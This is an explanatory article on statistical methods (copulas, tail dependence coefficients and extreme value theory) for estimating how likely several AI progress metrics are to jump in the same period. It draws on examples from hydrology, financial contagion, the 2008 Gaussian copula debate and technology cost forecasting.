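# Estimating the chance that several AI metrics jump together: tail dependence, copulas and multivariate extreme value methods

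## What a joint jump is and what is needed to estimate its probability

Researchers track AI progress with numerical metrics, such as the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) or the length of the tasks that a system can finish. Occasionally a metric moves much further in a year than you would expect from its history. A joint jump happens when two or more metrics do this in the same period. Estimating its probability is a problem in multivariate extreme value statistics, which hydrologists use to study whether two rivers will flood together and risk managers use to study whether two investments will collapse on the same day.

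Suppose that each of two metrics has a 5% chance of jumping in a given year. If the metrics are independent, the chance that both jump in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which is 0.25%, or about once in 400 years. If they always jump together, the chance is 5%, or once in 20 years. The two single-metric probabilities are consistent with every value in this twentyfold range, and knowing them more precisely would not narrow it.

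The floor of 0.25% assumes that a jump in one metric never makes a jump in the other less likely (non-negative dependence). Without this assumption the floor is zero, because the two metrics could in principle never jump together. That might happen if developers had to choose which of two capabilities to spend their computing power on. Negative dependence seems less plausible than non-negative dependence for metrics that score the same models, but a forecaster should still state the assumption.

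Stronger dependence raises the chance that both metrics jump but lowers the chance that *at least one* does. The chance of at least one jump is 9.75% if the two metrics are independent and 5% if they always jump together. So evidence of stronger dependence should reassure someone who worries about any jump at all and concern someone who worries about several at once.

### From a progress series to a jump

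An increment is the change in a metric from one period to the next, on a stated scale. If the length of task a system can finish rises from 30 to 120 minutes in a year, the increment is 2 when counted in doublings. Logarithmic scales like this one are standard in finance. For example, Kiriliouk and Zhou (2024), in *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series*, take the logarithm of the ratio of each day's share index to the previous day's.

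Whether an increment of 2 doublings is remarkable depends on what people expected. If the trend was 1 doubling a year and increments usually vary around it by about half a doubling, the year's surprise is (2 − 1) / 0.5 = 2. A jump is a surprise above a threshold that the forecaster fixed in advance. If surprises follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, 5% of them are above 1.645, so with that threshold the year counts as a jump. Kiriliouk and Zhou describe the same sequence for share prices, fitting a model of the ordinary movement first and then applying extreme value methods to the residuals, the part that the model did not predict.

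The thresholds need to be set in advance, because an analyst who picks them after seeing the data can place them so that two memorable moves both qualify. The period also needs to be set in advance. If it is the calendar year, jumps in December and the following January don't count as a joint jump. A 5% chance per year also differs from a 5% chance per quarter. The definition also needs to state the number of metrics and how many of them have to jump. With three independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of jumping, the chance that at least two jump is about 0.73%, and the chance that all three do is 0.0125%.

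A metric's margin is the probability distribution of that metric alone. In the example, the margin puts half of the surprises below 0 and 5% above 1.645. It fully describes how that metric behaves by itself, but not how it moves with another.

### Correlation, ranks and what each leaves out

The table below shows invented surprises in metrics A and B for five years. The last two columns give each value's rank, from lowest to highest, divided by six (the number of years plus one).

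| Year | A | B | Rank of A / 6 | Rank of B / 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Pearson correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Both metrics average zero here, so there are no means to subtract. The yearly products of A and B add up to 2.0 and the squares of each metric add up to 2.5, so the correlation is 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.8.

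Kendall's tau uses only the order of the values. Of the ten pairs that can be formed from the five years, eight have the same better year on both metrics. The other two pairs (years 1 and 2, and years 3 and 4) have opposite orders on the two metrics. Tau is the share of pairs with the same order minus the share with opposite orders, which here is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

If both metrics jump in year 5, with surprises of 3 instead of 1, the correlation rises to 0.95. Tau stays at 0.6 because year 5 already had the highest surprise for both. Neither number is the chance of a joint jump. Tau doesn't take the size of the move into account. The correlation does, but it combines how the metrics move together with how widely each one is spread.

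This mixing can be severe. *Everything you always wanted to know about copula modelling* (Genest, 2011) lists among the drawbacks of Pearson correlation that its value depends on the margins and can be close to zero even under strong dependence. The paper's example is two variables whose logarithms are normally distributed. If one logarithm is an increasing linear function of the other, and their standard deviations are 1 and 3, the correlation is 1 on the logarithmic scale but only about 0.16 on the raw scale. Two forecasters could therefore reach opposite views of how closely the same two AI metrics are linked if one plots them on a logarithmic scale and the other does not. Kendall's tau would be 1 on either scale.

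Ranks avoid the problem because they discard the margins and keep only which level of A came with which level of B. The last two columns of the table are the same whether the surprises in year 5 were 1 or 3, and any other scale that keeps the order would also leave them unchanged. But the highest entry is 0.83, so five years of data contain nothing beyond the 95% level. A series needs at least twenty observations before its top rank exceeds 0.95.

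### Sklar's theorem

The mathematician Abe Sklar showed in 1959 that this separation of margins from pairing is always possible. In words: any joint distribution consists of its margins and a function that joins them, the copula, and conversely any copula combined with any margins gives a valid joint distribution. In symbols,

F(x, y) = C(G(x), H(y)).

F(x, y) is the probability that A's surprise is at most x and B's is at most y. G(x) is the probability that A's surprise is at most x, whatever B's is, and H(y) is the probability that B's is at most y, whatever A's is. C is the copula, a joint distribution for two quantities that are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the ranks in the table roughly are.

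Each metric stays below its jump threshold with probability 0.95, so the copula value C(0.95, 0.95) is the probability that neither jumps. The probability that both jump is then 1 − 0.95 − 0.95 + C(0.95, 0.95), or C(0.95, 0.95) − 0.90, so it depends only on that copula value. Under independence, the copula is the product of its two arguments, 0.9025, and the joint probability is 0.25%. If the metrics always move together, the copula is the smaller of the two arguments, 0.95, and the joint probability is 5%, twenty times as high.

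Sklar's theorem separates margins from dependence cleanly only if every variable is continuous, which matters for AI data. Geenens (2023), in *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)*, found that the French original does not contain the theorem in its textbook form. Sklar first stated that a unique joining function exists on the values that the margins actually take, and then that this function can be extended to a full copula, in general in more than one way. No extension is needed in the continuous case. With ties and lumps in the data, Geenens argues, the joining function still depends partly on the margins, and even Kendall's tau depends on them.

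A record score that stays flat for three quarters and then leaps is this kind of lumpy variable. In the extreme case, a forecaster writes down only "jump" or "no jump" for each year. Those data determine the copula at a single interior point, (0.95, 0.95), which is enough to give the joint probability at that threshold but not at any other. It seems wiser to keep the surprises on a fine scale and apply the threshold last.

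### Chi, lambda and the two kinds of tail

Because only the upper corner of the copula matters for joint jumps, extreme value statisticians describe it with a conditional probability. Chi(u) is the probability that one metric exceeds its u-quantile (the value that it stays below with probability u), given that the other metric exceeds its own. In terms of the copula,

chi(u) = (1 − 2u + C(u, u)) / (1 − u).

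At u = 0.95, the probability of a joint jump is 0.05 × chi(0.95). Under independence chi(0.95) is 0.05, and under perfect positive dependence it is 1. If a forecaster believes that three in ten jumps in A come with a jump in B, chi(0.95) is 0.3 and the joint probability is 1.5%. This only restates the unknown, but in a form that is easier to reason about, since people can have an opinion on how often a leap in coding ability would come with a leap in mathematics, while hardly anyone has one about C(0.95, 0.95).

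*Modeling high and low extremes with a novel dynamic spatio-temporal model* (2025) applies the measure to pairs of places, with floods and heat waves as typical uses. For more than two variables, *Extreme value methods for estimating rare events in Utopia* (2023) divides the probability that all of them exceed their u-quantiles by 1 − u.

As u approaches 1, the jumps become rarer and chi(u) approaches the tail dependence coefficient, lambda. (Some statisticians also write chi for this limit; OpenTURNS's *Tail dependence coefficients* attributes the two symbols to two communities of statisticians.) If lambda is above zero, the metrics are asymptotically dependent, meaning that, given a jump in one, the chance of an equally rare jump in the other does not fall to zero as the jumps become more extreme. If lambda is zero, they are asymptotically independent. *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*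 (Frahm, Junker and Schmidt, 2005) points out that lambda depends only on the copula, so applying a strictly increasing transformation to a metric does not change it. Lambda here always refers to upward jumps; sudden stalls have a separate lower-tail coefficient, which may differ.

### Why the finite threshold usually matters more than the limit

"Asymptotically independent" sounds like "independent", and a reader who takes it that way will go badly wrong. The commonest example is a pair of metrics with the dependence of a bivariate normal distribution (the Gaussian copula, one of several families that a forecaster can choose from). As *Advances in Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2020) notes, such a pair is asymptotically dependent only if its correlation is exactly 1. Take a correlation of 0.5, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of one third. Lambda is zero, yet chi(u) at thresholds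 that a forecaster might care about is nowhere near its value under independence:

| Chance that a single metric jumps | chi(u) if independent | chi(u), normal pair with correlation 0.5 | Chance of a joint jump for that pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (u = 0.95) | 0.05 | 0.24 | 1.2% |
| 1% (u = 0.99) | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.13% |
| 0.1% (u = 0.999) | 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.0054% |

Treating the two metrics as independent because lambda is zero would give a joint probability of 5% times 5%, or 0.25%. The true figure is 1.2%, nearly five times as high. This ratio grows as the jumps get rarer. At the 0.1% level, chi has fallen to 0.054, but joint jumps are still about 54 times as frequent as they would be under independence. Ledford and Tawn's coefficient eta describes how fast the joint probability falls in such cases.

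The opposite mistake is to measure chi at a moderate threshold and assume that it stays the same at higher ones. For the pair in the table, applying 0.24 to jumps that each have a 0.1% chance would give a joint probability of 0.024%, about four and a half times too high. *Dissecting the multivariate extremal index and tail dependence* (2017) warns of this overestimate when asymptotic dependence is assumed in data that lack it. *On the tail dependence in bivariate hydrological frequency analysis* (Lekina, Chebana and Ouarda, 2015) found that the upper tail coefficient alone can mislead in either direction, and recommends using more than one measure.

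Lambda is also a limit, so nobody can observe it directly. *Extreme value methods for estimating rare events in Utopia* treats lambda as unknown in practice and uses chi(u) at a high threshold instead. That threshold can be very high for share prices, since the index that Kiriliouk and Zhou study has 15,605 daily values. An AI metric with ten to thirty observations has perhaps one or two beyond its 95% level. But a forecaster who asks about 5% jumps needs only chi(0.95), so it makes sense to concentrate on estimating that value. Lambda becomes important when the question concerns jumps rarer than any on record, because the answer then depends on an assumption about how chi(u) behaves beyond the data.

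To estimate the probability of a joint jump, the forecaster first chooses the metrics, scale, period and threshold. The forecaster turns each series into surprises, then converts the surprises to ranks to remove the margins. A copula fitted to the ranks gives chi at the chosen threshold. Multiplying chi by 5%, the probability that a single metric jumps, gives the probability of a joint jump. For rarer jumps, an extreme value model extends the result beyond the data. The forecaster then checks how far so few observations can support the estimate, adds evidence from shared causes, related series and prior judgement, and reports a range.

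## Why correlation in ordinary periods can understate or overstate joint extremes

A metric with a 5% chance of jumping each year jumps once in twenty years on average. A correlation computed from twenty annual surprises therefore mostly reflects years in which neither metric jumped. A forecaster who uses it to estimate the chance of a joint jump is assuming that the metrics are related in the same way in the rare years when they do jump. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate can be too low or too high, as illustrated by two invented cases that are simple enough to solve exactly.

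### Uncorrelated metrics with a shared shock

Suppose metrics A and B move independently in ordinary years. In 2% of years, a shared shock, such as a new training method that improves almost everything, makes both metrics jump. Each metric can also jump for unrelated reasons, and its total chance of jumping in a given year is the usual 5%.

Let q be the chance that a metric jumps in a year without a shock. Such years make up 98% of the total, so

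0.05 = 0.02 + 0.98 × q,

which gives q = 0.0306. Both metrics jump if the shock arrives, or if it doesn't and two separate jumps happen to coincide:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² = 0.0209.

The joint probability is about 2.1%, or once in 48 years, compared with 0.25% if the metrics were independent. Dividing this probability by 5% gives a chi(0.95) of about 0.42. Two metrics joined by a Gaussian copula would jump together this often only if their correlation were about 0.73, but the correlation in ordinary years is zero.

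Coincidence contributes only 0.09 percentage points of the 2.1% joint probability, and the shock contributes the rest. If the shock had a 1% chance instead of 2%, with everything else adjusted to keep each metric at 5%, the joint probability would be about 1.2%. If the shock had a 4% chance, the joint probability would be 4.0%. The forecaster has to estimate the shock's probability from evidence about causes, because the ordinary years contain no information about it. A ten-year record has an 82% chance of containing no shock.

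The calculation also assumes that the shock always makes every metric jump. If each metric instead has a separate 0.7 chance of jumping when the shock occurs, q rises to 0.0367 and the joint probability falls to about 1.1%. That is half the earlier figure but still more than four times the figure under independence.

### Correlated metrics with separate jumps

Now take two metrics that score the same models and rise with the same spending on computing power. Their ordinary surprises have a correlation of 0.8. Large jumps, however, have causes that affect only one metric, such as a specialised tool that a developer builds for one kind of task. Each metric has a 4% chance of a large jump in a given year, and these jumps are independent of each other and of the ordinary surprises.

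If the threshold is so high that only large jumps cross it, both metrics jump with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.8 gives 1.9%, overestimating the true probability by a factor of about twelve.

At the 5% threshold used elsewhere, ordinary variation has to supply the remaining jumps. It crosses the threshold in 1.04% of the years without a large jump, since 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104 = 0.05. A joint jump can then happen in three ways:

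- Both metrics have a large jump (0.16%).
- One has a large jump while the other crosses the threshold through ordinary variation (2 × 0.04 × 0.96 × 0.0104, or 0.08%).
- Both cross it through ordinary variation, which the correlation of 0.8 makes fairly common (0.36%).

The total is 0.60%, and the Gaussian copula's figure is 2.5%.

| Case | Correlation in ordinary years | Chance that each metric jumps | Joint probability from a Gaussian copula with that correlation | True joint probability |
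|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared shock | 0 | 5% | 0.25% | 2.1% |
| Separate jumps | 0.8 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.60% |
| Separate jumps, higher threshold | 0.8 | 4% | 1.9% | 0.16% |

Correlation even puts the two pairs in the wrong order. At the 5% threshold, the uncorrelated pair is about three and a half times as likely to jump together as the pair with a correlation of 0.8.

### Why correlation rises in turbulent periods

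Computing a correlation only from turbulent periods can raise it even when the dependence between the variables never changes, as Boyer, Gibson and Loretan (1997) proved for normal variables in *Pitfalls in Tests for Changes in Correlations*. Risk managers in finance computed correlations this way for years and usually found that they rose in a crisis, a pattern they called correlation breakdown.

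Their argument starts from the fact that any normal pair with correlation ρ can be built from x and an independent noise term v. If both variables have mean 0 and variance 1, then y = ρx + √(1 − ρ²) × v. Now keep only the observations in which x falls in some set A. If the selection makes x vary more widely, the part of y that comes from x varies more too, while the noise varies as much as before. So x accounts for a larger share of the movement in y, and the measured correlation goes up. In symbols, the correlation within the selected observations is

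ρ_A = ρ / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²) × Var(x) / Var(x | A)),

where Var(x | A) is the variance of x among the selected observations.

In an example with ρ = 0.5, turbulence is defined as the 10% of observations in which x is furthest from its average, half of them high and half low. The variance of x in these observations is about 4.39 times its overall variance, so the measured correlation is 0.5 / √(0.25 + 0.75 / 4.39) = 0.77. Among the remaining 90% it is 0.415. An analyst who compared the two would conclude that the link nearly doubles under stress, although all the data came from a single distribution with a correlation of 0.5.

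The direction of the error depends on how the analyst selects observations. If turbulence means only the highest tenth of x (a one-sided selection), the selected values lie close together, their variance is 0.169, and the measured correlation falls to 0.23. A two-sided selection keeps a high group and a low group of points, and the distance between them makes the relationship look strong. Malevergne and Sornette, in *Investigating Extreme Dependences*, derived the limits of both cases for normal pairs. As the threshold rises, the one-sided correlation goes slowly to 0 and the two-sided correlation goes to 1, for any original correlation strictly between 0 and 1.

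Someone forecasting AI progress cares about upward jumps, so the relevant correlation is the one-sided kind, calculated only from the best years. A low value does not by itself show that the link between the metrics has weakened. The limit of this correlation as the threshold rises also does not determine lambda. Malevergne and Sornette found models in which the correlation goes to zero and models in which it does not, both when lambda is zero and when it is positive. Chi(u) is safer, but it still needs to be compared with a benchmark at the same threshold, such as its value for a normal pair.

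Real data can follow the constant-dependence pattern closely. Boyer and colleagues studied daily changes in the German and Japanese exchange rates against the dollar from 1991 to 1998, which had an overall correlation of 0.504. The correlation was 0.726 on the 10% of days with the largest German moves in either direction and 0.386 on the other days. Both values lie inside the 90% intervals they simulated for two normally distributed variables with constant correlation. They also grouped the data by month and found higher correlations in the volatile months, mostly within the range constant dependence would produce.

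This shows only that splitting the sample could not reveal a change in the dependence between the exchange rates, which may still have changed. Boyer and colleagues accept, from other evidence, that correlations change over time. To test for a change, they recommend first specifying a model that lets dependence differ between quiet and turbulent regimes, then estimating it and checking whether the regimes differ.

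### The argument over contagion

The same bias bears on a question close to that of the shared shock: does a crisis create new links between markets, or does it pass along links that were already there? Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, defined contagion as a significant increase in the correlation between markets after a shock to one of them. They corrected the measured correlation by running the bias backwards:

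ρ = ρ_u / √(1 + δ × (1 − ρ_u²)).

Here ρ_u is the uncorrected correlation during the crisis, and δ is the proportional increase in the variance of the market where the crisis began.

Their main case was the fall of the Hong Kong stock market in October 1997. They compared Hong Kong's correlations with 27 other markets in the following month with those in a period going back to January 1996. The correlation rose significantly in 15 markets before the correction, but only in Italy after it. The correction lowered the average correlation during the turmoil from 0.53 to 0.32. It lowered the correlation for the Netherlands from 0.74 to 0.40, which corresponds to a δ of about 5.5. The corrected tests also found almost no contagion after the American crash of 1987 and the collapse of the Mexican peso in 1994.

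The corrected results are weaker evidence of constant links than the title suggests, because one month of turmoil gives imprecise estimates. Belgium's corrected correlation was 0.37, against 0.18 for the full period, but its standard error was 0.25. A test this imprecise could easily miss a real doubling.

The correction also assumes that no unobserved common shock hits both markets and that influence runs in only one direction. For joint jumps, the first assumption rules out the mechanism of most interest, since an unmeasured shared shock made the first worked case so different from independence. Forbes and Rigobon used interest rates as a proxy for common shocks and thought any remaining shocks had little effect.

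*Some Contagion, Some Interdependence* (Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia) re-examined the Hong Kong case with a more general test that depends on how much of Hong Kong's volatility was specific to Hong Kong. For plausible values, it found contagion in 5 of 17 countries. The later crisis of 2007 to 2009 provides firmer evidence that dependence can change. *How Did the Financial Crisis Alter the Correlations of U.S. Yield Spreads?* (Contessi, De Pace and Guidolin, 2014) tested 11 yield spreads (differences between interest rates on different kinds of debt) for breaks and found that the correlations changed significantly during that crisis.

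A forecaster who sees two AI metrics move more closely together in an eventful year should not yet conclude that the relationship between them has changed, because a constant relationship may explain it. But failing to find a change in a short record is poor evidence that the dependence will hold in the next jump.

### Falls and rises in share prices

Researchers found a difference between falls and rises once they compared extreme returns with the right benchmark. Longin and Solnik (2000), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, used 456 months of returns from 1959 to 1996 for the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They paired the American market with each of the others and fitted an extreme value model to the returns beyond a threshold. The model's dependence parameter α runs from 0 (total dependence) to 1 (asymptotic independence), and they reported 1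 − α² as the correlation of extreme returns.

Returns in the American and British markets had an ordinary correlation of 0.519. The next table gives the correlation of their extreme returns at increasing distances from the average, and the correlation Longin and Solnik found by simulating a pair of normal variables with the same ordinary correlation.

| Distance from average monthly return | Falls | Rises | Normal pair |
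|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.530 | 0.415 | 0.51 |
| 3 points | 0.579 | 0.353 | 0.44 |
| 5 points | 0.553 | 0.360 | 0.39 |
| 8 points | 0.600 | 0.293 | 0.29 |
| 10 points | 0.676 | 0.189 | 0.21 |

The rises stay close to the normal pair, while the falls move away from it as they become larger. Longin and Solnik also used a simulation to choose the thresholds that best balanced bias against the loss of data. At these thresholds, the average across the four pairs was 0.505 for falls and 0.124 for rises, and the difference was statistically significant for three pairs.

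The figures are easier to use when converted to lambda, which equals 2 − 2^α in this model. At the chosen thresholds, the correlations between the American and British markets of 0.578 for falls and 0.226 for rises correspond to lambdas of about 0.43 and 0.16. No one would have expected a gap this large from the ordinary correlation of 0.519.

The same pattern appears within a single country. Ang and Chen, in *Asymmetric Correlations of Equity Portfolios*, compared groups of American shares with the whole market between 1963 and 1998, using daily, weekly and monthly returns. They computed the correlation only from periods in which both the group and the market were beyond a threshold on the same side. This selection lowers the correlation even in normally distributed data. For example, a normal pair with a correlation of 0.5 has a correlation of only 0.18 when both returns are more than one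 standard deviation below average. Ang and Chen therefore compared each value with what a normal distribution would give under the same selection. On the downside, the correlation averaged about 0.876, compared with about 0.76 for the normal distribution. On the upside, they could not distinguish the correlation from the normal value.

The result held even when Ang and Chen left out the crash of October 1987. The asymmetry was larger for small companies and for shares that had recently done badly. They then tried several models that let dependence differ between rises and falls. Models that switch between regimes came closest to the data, but none of the models reproduced the full asymmetry.

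These results support estimating the upper and lower tails separately, but they do not establish which tail upward jumps in AI metrics should resemble. Share prices rise together much as a normal pair does, but the relevant factor is probably whether the extreme moves share a cause. A new training method could be such a cause for upward jumps in AI metrics. It would be a mistake to borrow 0.16 just because AI progress and share prices both go up, or 0.43 just because AI jumps and crashes are both dramatic.

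Researchers also disagree about how strong dependence is further out in the tail. In *New Extreme-Value Dependence Measures and Finance Applications*, Poon, Rockinger and Tawn (2001) criticised financial models for assuming asymptotic dependence without testing for it, which can exaggerate the risk of simultaneous extremes. They found strong evidence for asymptotic independence in daily stock market returns. Their later article, *Extreme Value Dependence in Financial Markets* (2004), used five major stock indices and found that removing changing volatility from daily returns considerably reduced dependence in the joint tail. Part of the apparent link between extremes may therefore come from both markets being volatile at the same time.

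This is compatible with Longin and Solnik's results. They rejected the bivariate normal distribution for large falls at thresholds within the range of the data, where dependence can be stronger than that distribution implies even if lambda is zero. Their model also cannot represent dependence that fades gradually, since it gives either a positive lambda or asymptotic independence. Their evidence on the most extreme falls is thin, because the British market had only 19 monthly returns below −10% in 38 years. A question about 5% jumps in AI metrics does not require settling the dispute.

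### The Gaussian copula in the 2008 crisis

The best-known argument over a copula concerns loans. Banks pooled hundreds of loans and sold claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Junior tranches absorbed the first losses, so senior tranches lost money only if many borrowers defaulted. The value of a senior tranche therefore depended heavily on how likely the borrowers were to default together.

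David Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, offered a practical way to calculate the chance that several borrowers default together. He treated the time until each borrower's default as a random variable, derived its marginal distribution from the market prices of that borrower's debt, and joined these distributions with a Gaussian copula. A single correlation set the dependence between any two borrowers, and Li proposed using the correlation between their asset values. The simplified version that became common used the same correlation for every pair of borrowers in the pool.

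A small calculation shows how much the single number could matter. Take a very large pool of identical loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and a senior tranche that loses money if more than 20% of the loans default. With a common correlation ρ, the Gaussian copula gives the probability of this as

Φ((Φ⁻¹(0.05) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(0.20)) / √ρ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. At a correlation of 0.1 the probability is 0.4%. At 0.3 it is 4.3%, more than ten times as high, with no change in any individual loan.

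After the crisis, the journalist Felix Salmon (2009) made the formula famous in *Recipe for Disaster*, a *Wired* article that called it the formula that killed Wall Street. He argued that it let banks and rating agencies reduce a complicated set of relationships to one correlation. They estimated that correlation from only a few years of credit insurance prices, and house prices rose throughout those years. Statisticians also objected that a Gaussian copula has a lambda of zero and so gives too little weight to many defaults arriving at once. Both criticisms resemble the shared-shock case above, because a nationwide fall in house prices would hit almost every mortgage, and the calm years contained no example of one.

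The choice of copula was only part of the problem. If the correlation in the same invented pool stays at 0.1 but each loan's chance of default rises from 5% to 10%, the probability of a loss on the senior tranche rises from 0.4% to 6.3%. This is a larger effect than tripling the correlation. A bank that was too optimistic about individual mortgages would have badly underestimated its risk with any copula.

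These weaknesses were known before 2008. In *Pitfalls and alternatives*, published in the trade magazine *Risk*, Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann warned risk managers about relying on linear correlation. They had already circulated a working paper on these pitfalls in November 1998, which Longin and Solnik cite on the asymptotic independence of normal variables. In *The Devil is in the Tails*, Donnelly and Embrechts (2010) used this history to answer the charge that mathematics had caused the crisis. They agreed that the Gaussian copula was a poor model of joint defaults but pointed out that academics and practitioners had discussed its drawbacks well before the crisis.

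*The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, the first of two articles by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears (2014), draws on interviews with people who had built and used these models. They found that the modellers were often sharply critical of the Gaussian copula. Banks kept using it because traders at different banks could use its correlation to communicate about prices, and accountants accepted it as a basis for recording a deal's profit at the start. A better model of extreme losses would have had to replace it in all of these uses, most of which had little to do with how well it described the tail.

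## Turning progress series into comparable surprises

A benchmark score in per cent, a task length in minutes and a capability index in points have different units, and all three rise in most years. A forecaster has to remove both the units and the upward trend before checking whether the metrics jump together. Several choices in this process can create a false joint jump or hide a real one.

### Why correlating levels misleads

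The two invented series below both rise every year, but their increments are unrelated.

| Year | Level of A | Level of B | Increment of A | Increment of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A's two fast years coincide with one fast and one slow year in B, so the correlation between the increments is exactly zero. The correlation between the levels is 0.96. Ranking the levels doesn't help, because any two series that rise every year have a Kendall's tau of 1.

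Published correlations between AI benchmarks have a similar problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Someone who put 0.73 into a Gaussian copula would conclude that if two benchmarks each have a 5% chance of jumping, the chance of both jumping together is a little over 2%.

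But these correlations are calculated across models rather than across years, and newer models beat older ones on almost any test. Epoch AI warns about this, using the example of METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI systems can finish. The models with a time horizon range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models released so far apart will rank in much the same order on any benchmark. So 0.73 may reflect release dates as well as a common factor in ability, and we can learn little from it about surprises.

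Some pairs of benchmarks also have as few as five models in common. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 14 have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with any given order, so two unrelated benchmarks would correlate this strongly about 12% of the time.

The usual remedy is to compare increments instead of levels. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, did this for 51 products, relating each product's cost to the amount produced so far. With levels, the errors for about half the products drifted slowly instead of scattering around the fitted line, a warning sign of spurious regression. They switched to yearly changes, but noted that this did not solve the problem well in their model, where the average change stays in the data. The forecaster therefore also has to subtract the average increment, as the definition of a surprise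 requires.

### Farmer and Lafond's procedure

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how to make surprises comparable across technology cost series. They needed a common unit to pool forecast errors for products as different as transistors and milk, and a forecaster of joint jumps needs one too.

They begin by taking the logarithm of the cost, so that equal percentage changes count equally. They then model the log cost y as a random walk with drift:

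y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t.

The drift μ is the expected change per year, and n_t is random noise whose standard deviation K is the technology's volatility. The usual alternative is a straight trend line fitted to the levels, which implies that the cost soon returns to the line after an unusually good year, whereas in a random walk the gain is permanent. If progress continues from the new level after a jump, every following year will also be far from the old trend line, and a forecaster who used the line would count a single jump several times.

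Next, they estimate the drift and the volatility from the m most recent changes, as their average and their standard deviation. They forecast the cost τ years ahead, subtract the forecast from the actual value to get the error E, and calculate

E / (K × √(τ + τ²/m)),

using the estimated K. Under the square root, τ accounts for the noise that builds up over the forecast period and τ²/m for the error in the estimated drift. The result follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution has heavier tails than the normal, because the volatility is itself an estimate.

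In the earlier example of task length, a rise of 2 doublings was a surprise of 2. If the forecaster knew the trend and the variation exactly, a surprise at least this large would have a probability of 2.3%. But suppose the forecaster estimates both from only five past increments: 0.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 1.5 doublings. Their average is 1 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the surprise is still 2. Dividing it by √1.2 gives 1.83, and a Student t variable with 4 degrees of freedom exceeds this 7.1% of the time, so the year no longer counts as a 5% jump.

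A forecaster who ignores this correction will find too many jumps, and the error is larger for joint jumps. The next table shows the error when the noise is normal and the forecaster keeps the threshold of 1.645.

| Past increments used | Correct threshold for a 5% jump | Actual chance of exceeding 1.645 | Chance that two independent metrics both exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.34 | 10.4% | 1.1% |
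| 10 | 1.92 | 7.6% | 0.57% |
| 20 | 1.77 | 6.2% | 0.39% |
| Unlimited | 1.645 | 5% | 0.25% |

With five past increments, two independent metrics appear to jump together more than four times as often as they should. It is safer to convert each surprise to a probability using the right t distribution (0.929 in the example) and compare the probabilities. This puts metrics with histories of different lengths on the same scale.

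Farmer and Lafond also found that fast years tend to follow fast years. They allowed for this by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next:

y_t − y_{t−1} = μ + v_t + θ × v_{t−1}.

Their series were too short to estimate θ reliably for each technology, with estimates ranging from −1 to 1, so they used a single value for all of them. The individual estimates averaged 0.25, but matching the observed forecast errors required 0.63. With no carry-over (θ = 0), the model predicted squared errors only about half as large as the observed ones.

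Some of this carry-over may arise because many of the costs are annual averages. A sudden drop in July lowers that year's average by only about half the drop, and the rest appears the following year. Forecasters can avoid this for AI metrics by using the value at the end of each period. If the carry-over is real, a shared shock can raise two metrics for two years running and look like two joint jumps. Subtracting θ times the previous year's shock removes the repeat, although Farmer and Lafond found that this kind of adjustment improved their forecasts by only a few per cent.

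### What the technology data showed

Most of the data came from the Performance Curve Database, a collection of cost series at the Santa Fe Institute. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. More than half are chemicals, and the others include computer hardware, energy, household goods, food and DNA sequencing. The series run from 8 to 79 years, and many have only 15 or 20 points.

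The procedure was tested on each past year in turn by making forecasts from the five changes before it and comparing them with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. With θ at 0.63, the errors from all the technologies fitted the predicted Student distribution.

Technologies that improved faster were more volatile. On average, volatility was 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, both in natural logarithms. If an AI metric that doubles every year followed this relationship, its usual variation would be about 0.8 doublings, and a year with 2 doublings would be a surprise of only 1.3. A forecaster with a very short series could use this as a rough check, though few of the technologies improved that quickly.

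Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails in the forecast errors beyond those of the Student distribution. In their simulations, heavy-tailed noise increased the errors mainly at short horizons, whereas the real errors were larger than the simple model predicted at all horizons. Autocorrelation explained this pattern better.

This is some reason not to assume that extreme surprises are common, but it is a weaker reason for one-year jumps. At horizons of one and two years, where heavy tails would show up, the observed errors were larger than even the model with autocorrelation predicted. The gap was within the range of chance, but only just at one year. Selecting technologies with a clear trend may also have removed some of the most erratic ones.

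The study tells us much less about dependence. Farmer and Lafond dropped technologies that were too similar, and Lafond and colleagues say they chose theirs to minimise correlations between series. This makes sense for testing forecasts of single technologies, because including near-duplicates would count the same evidence twice, but it also removes the pairs most likely to jump together.

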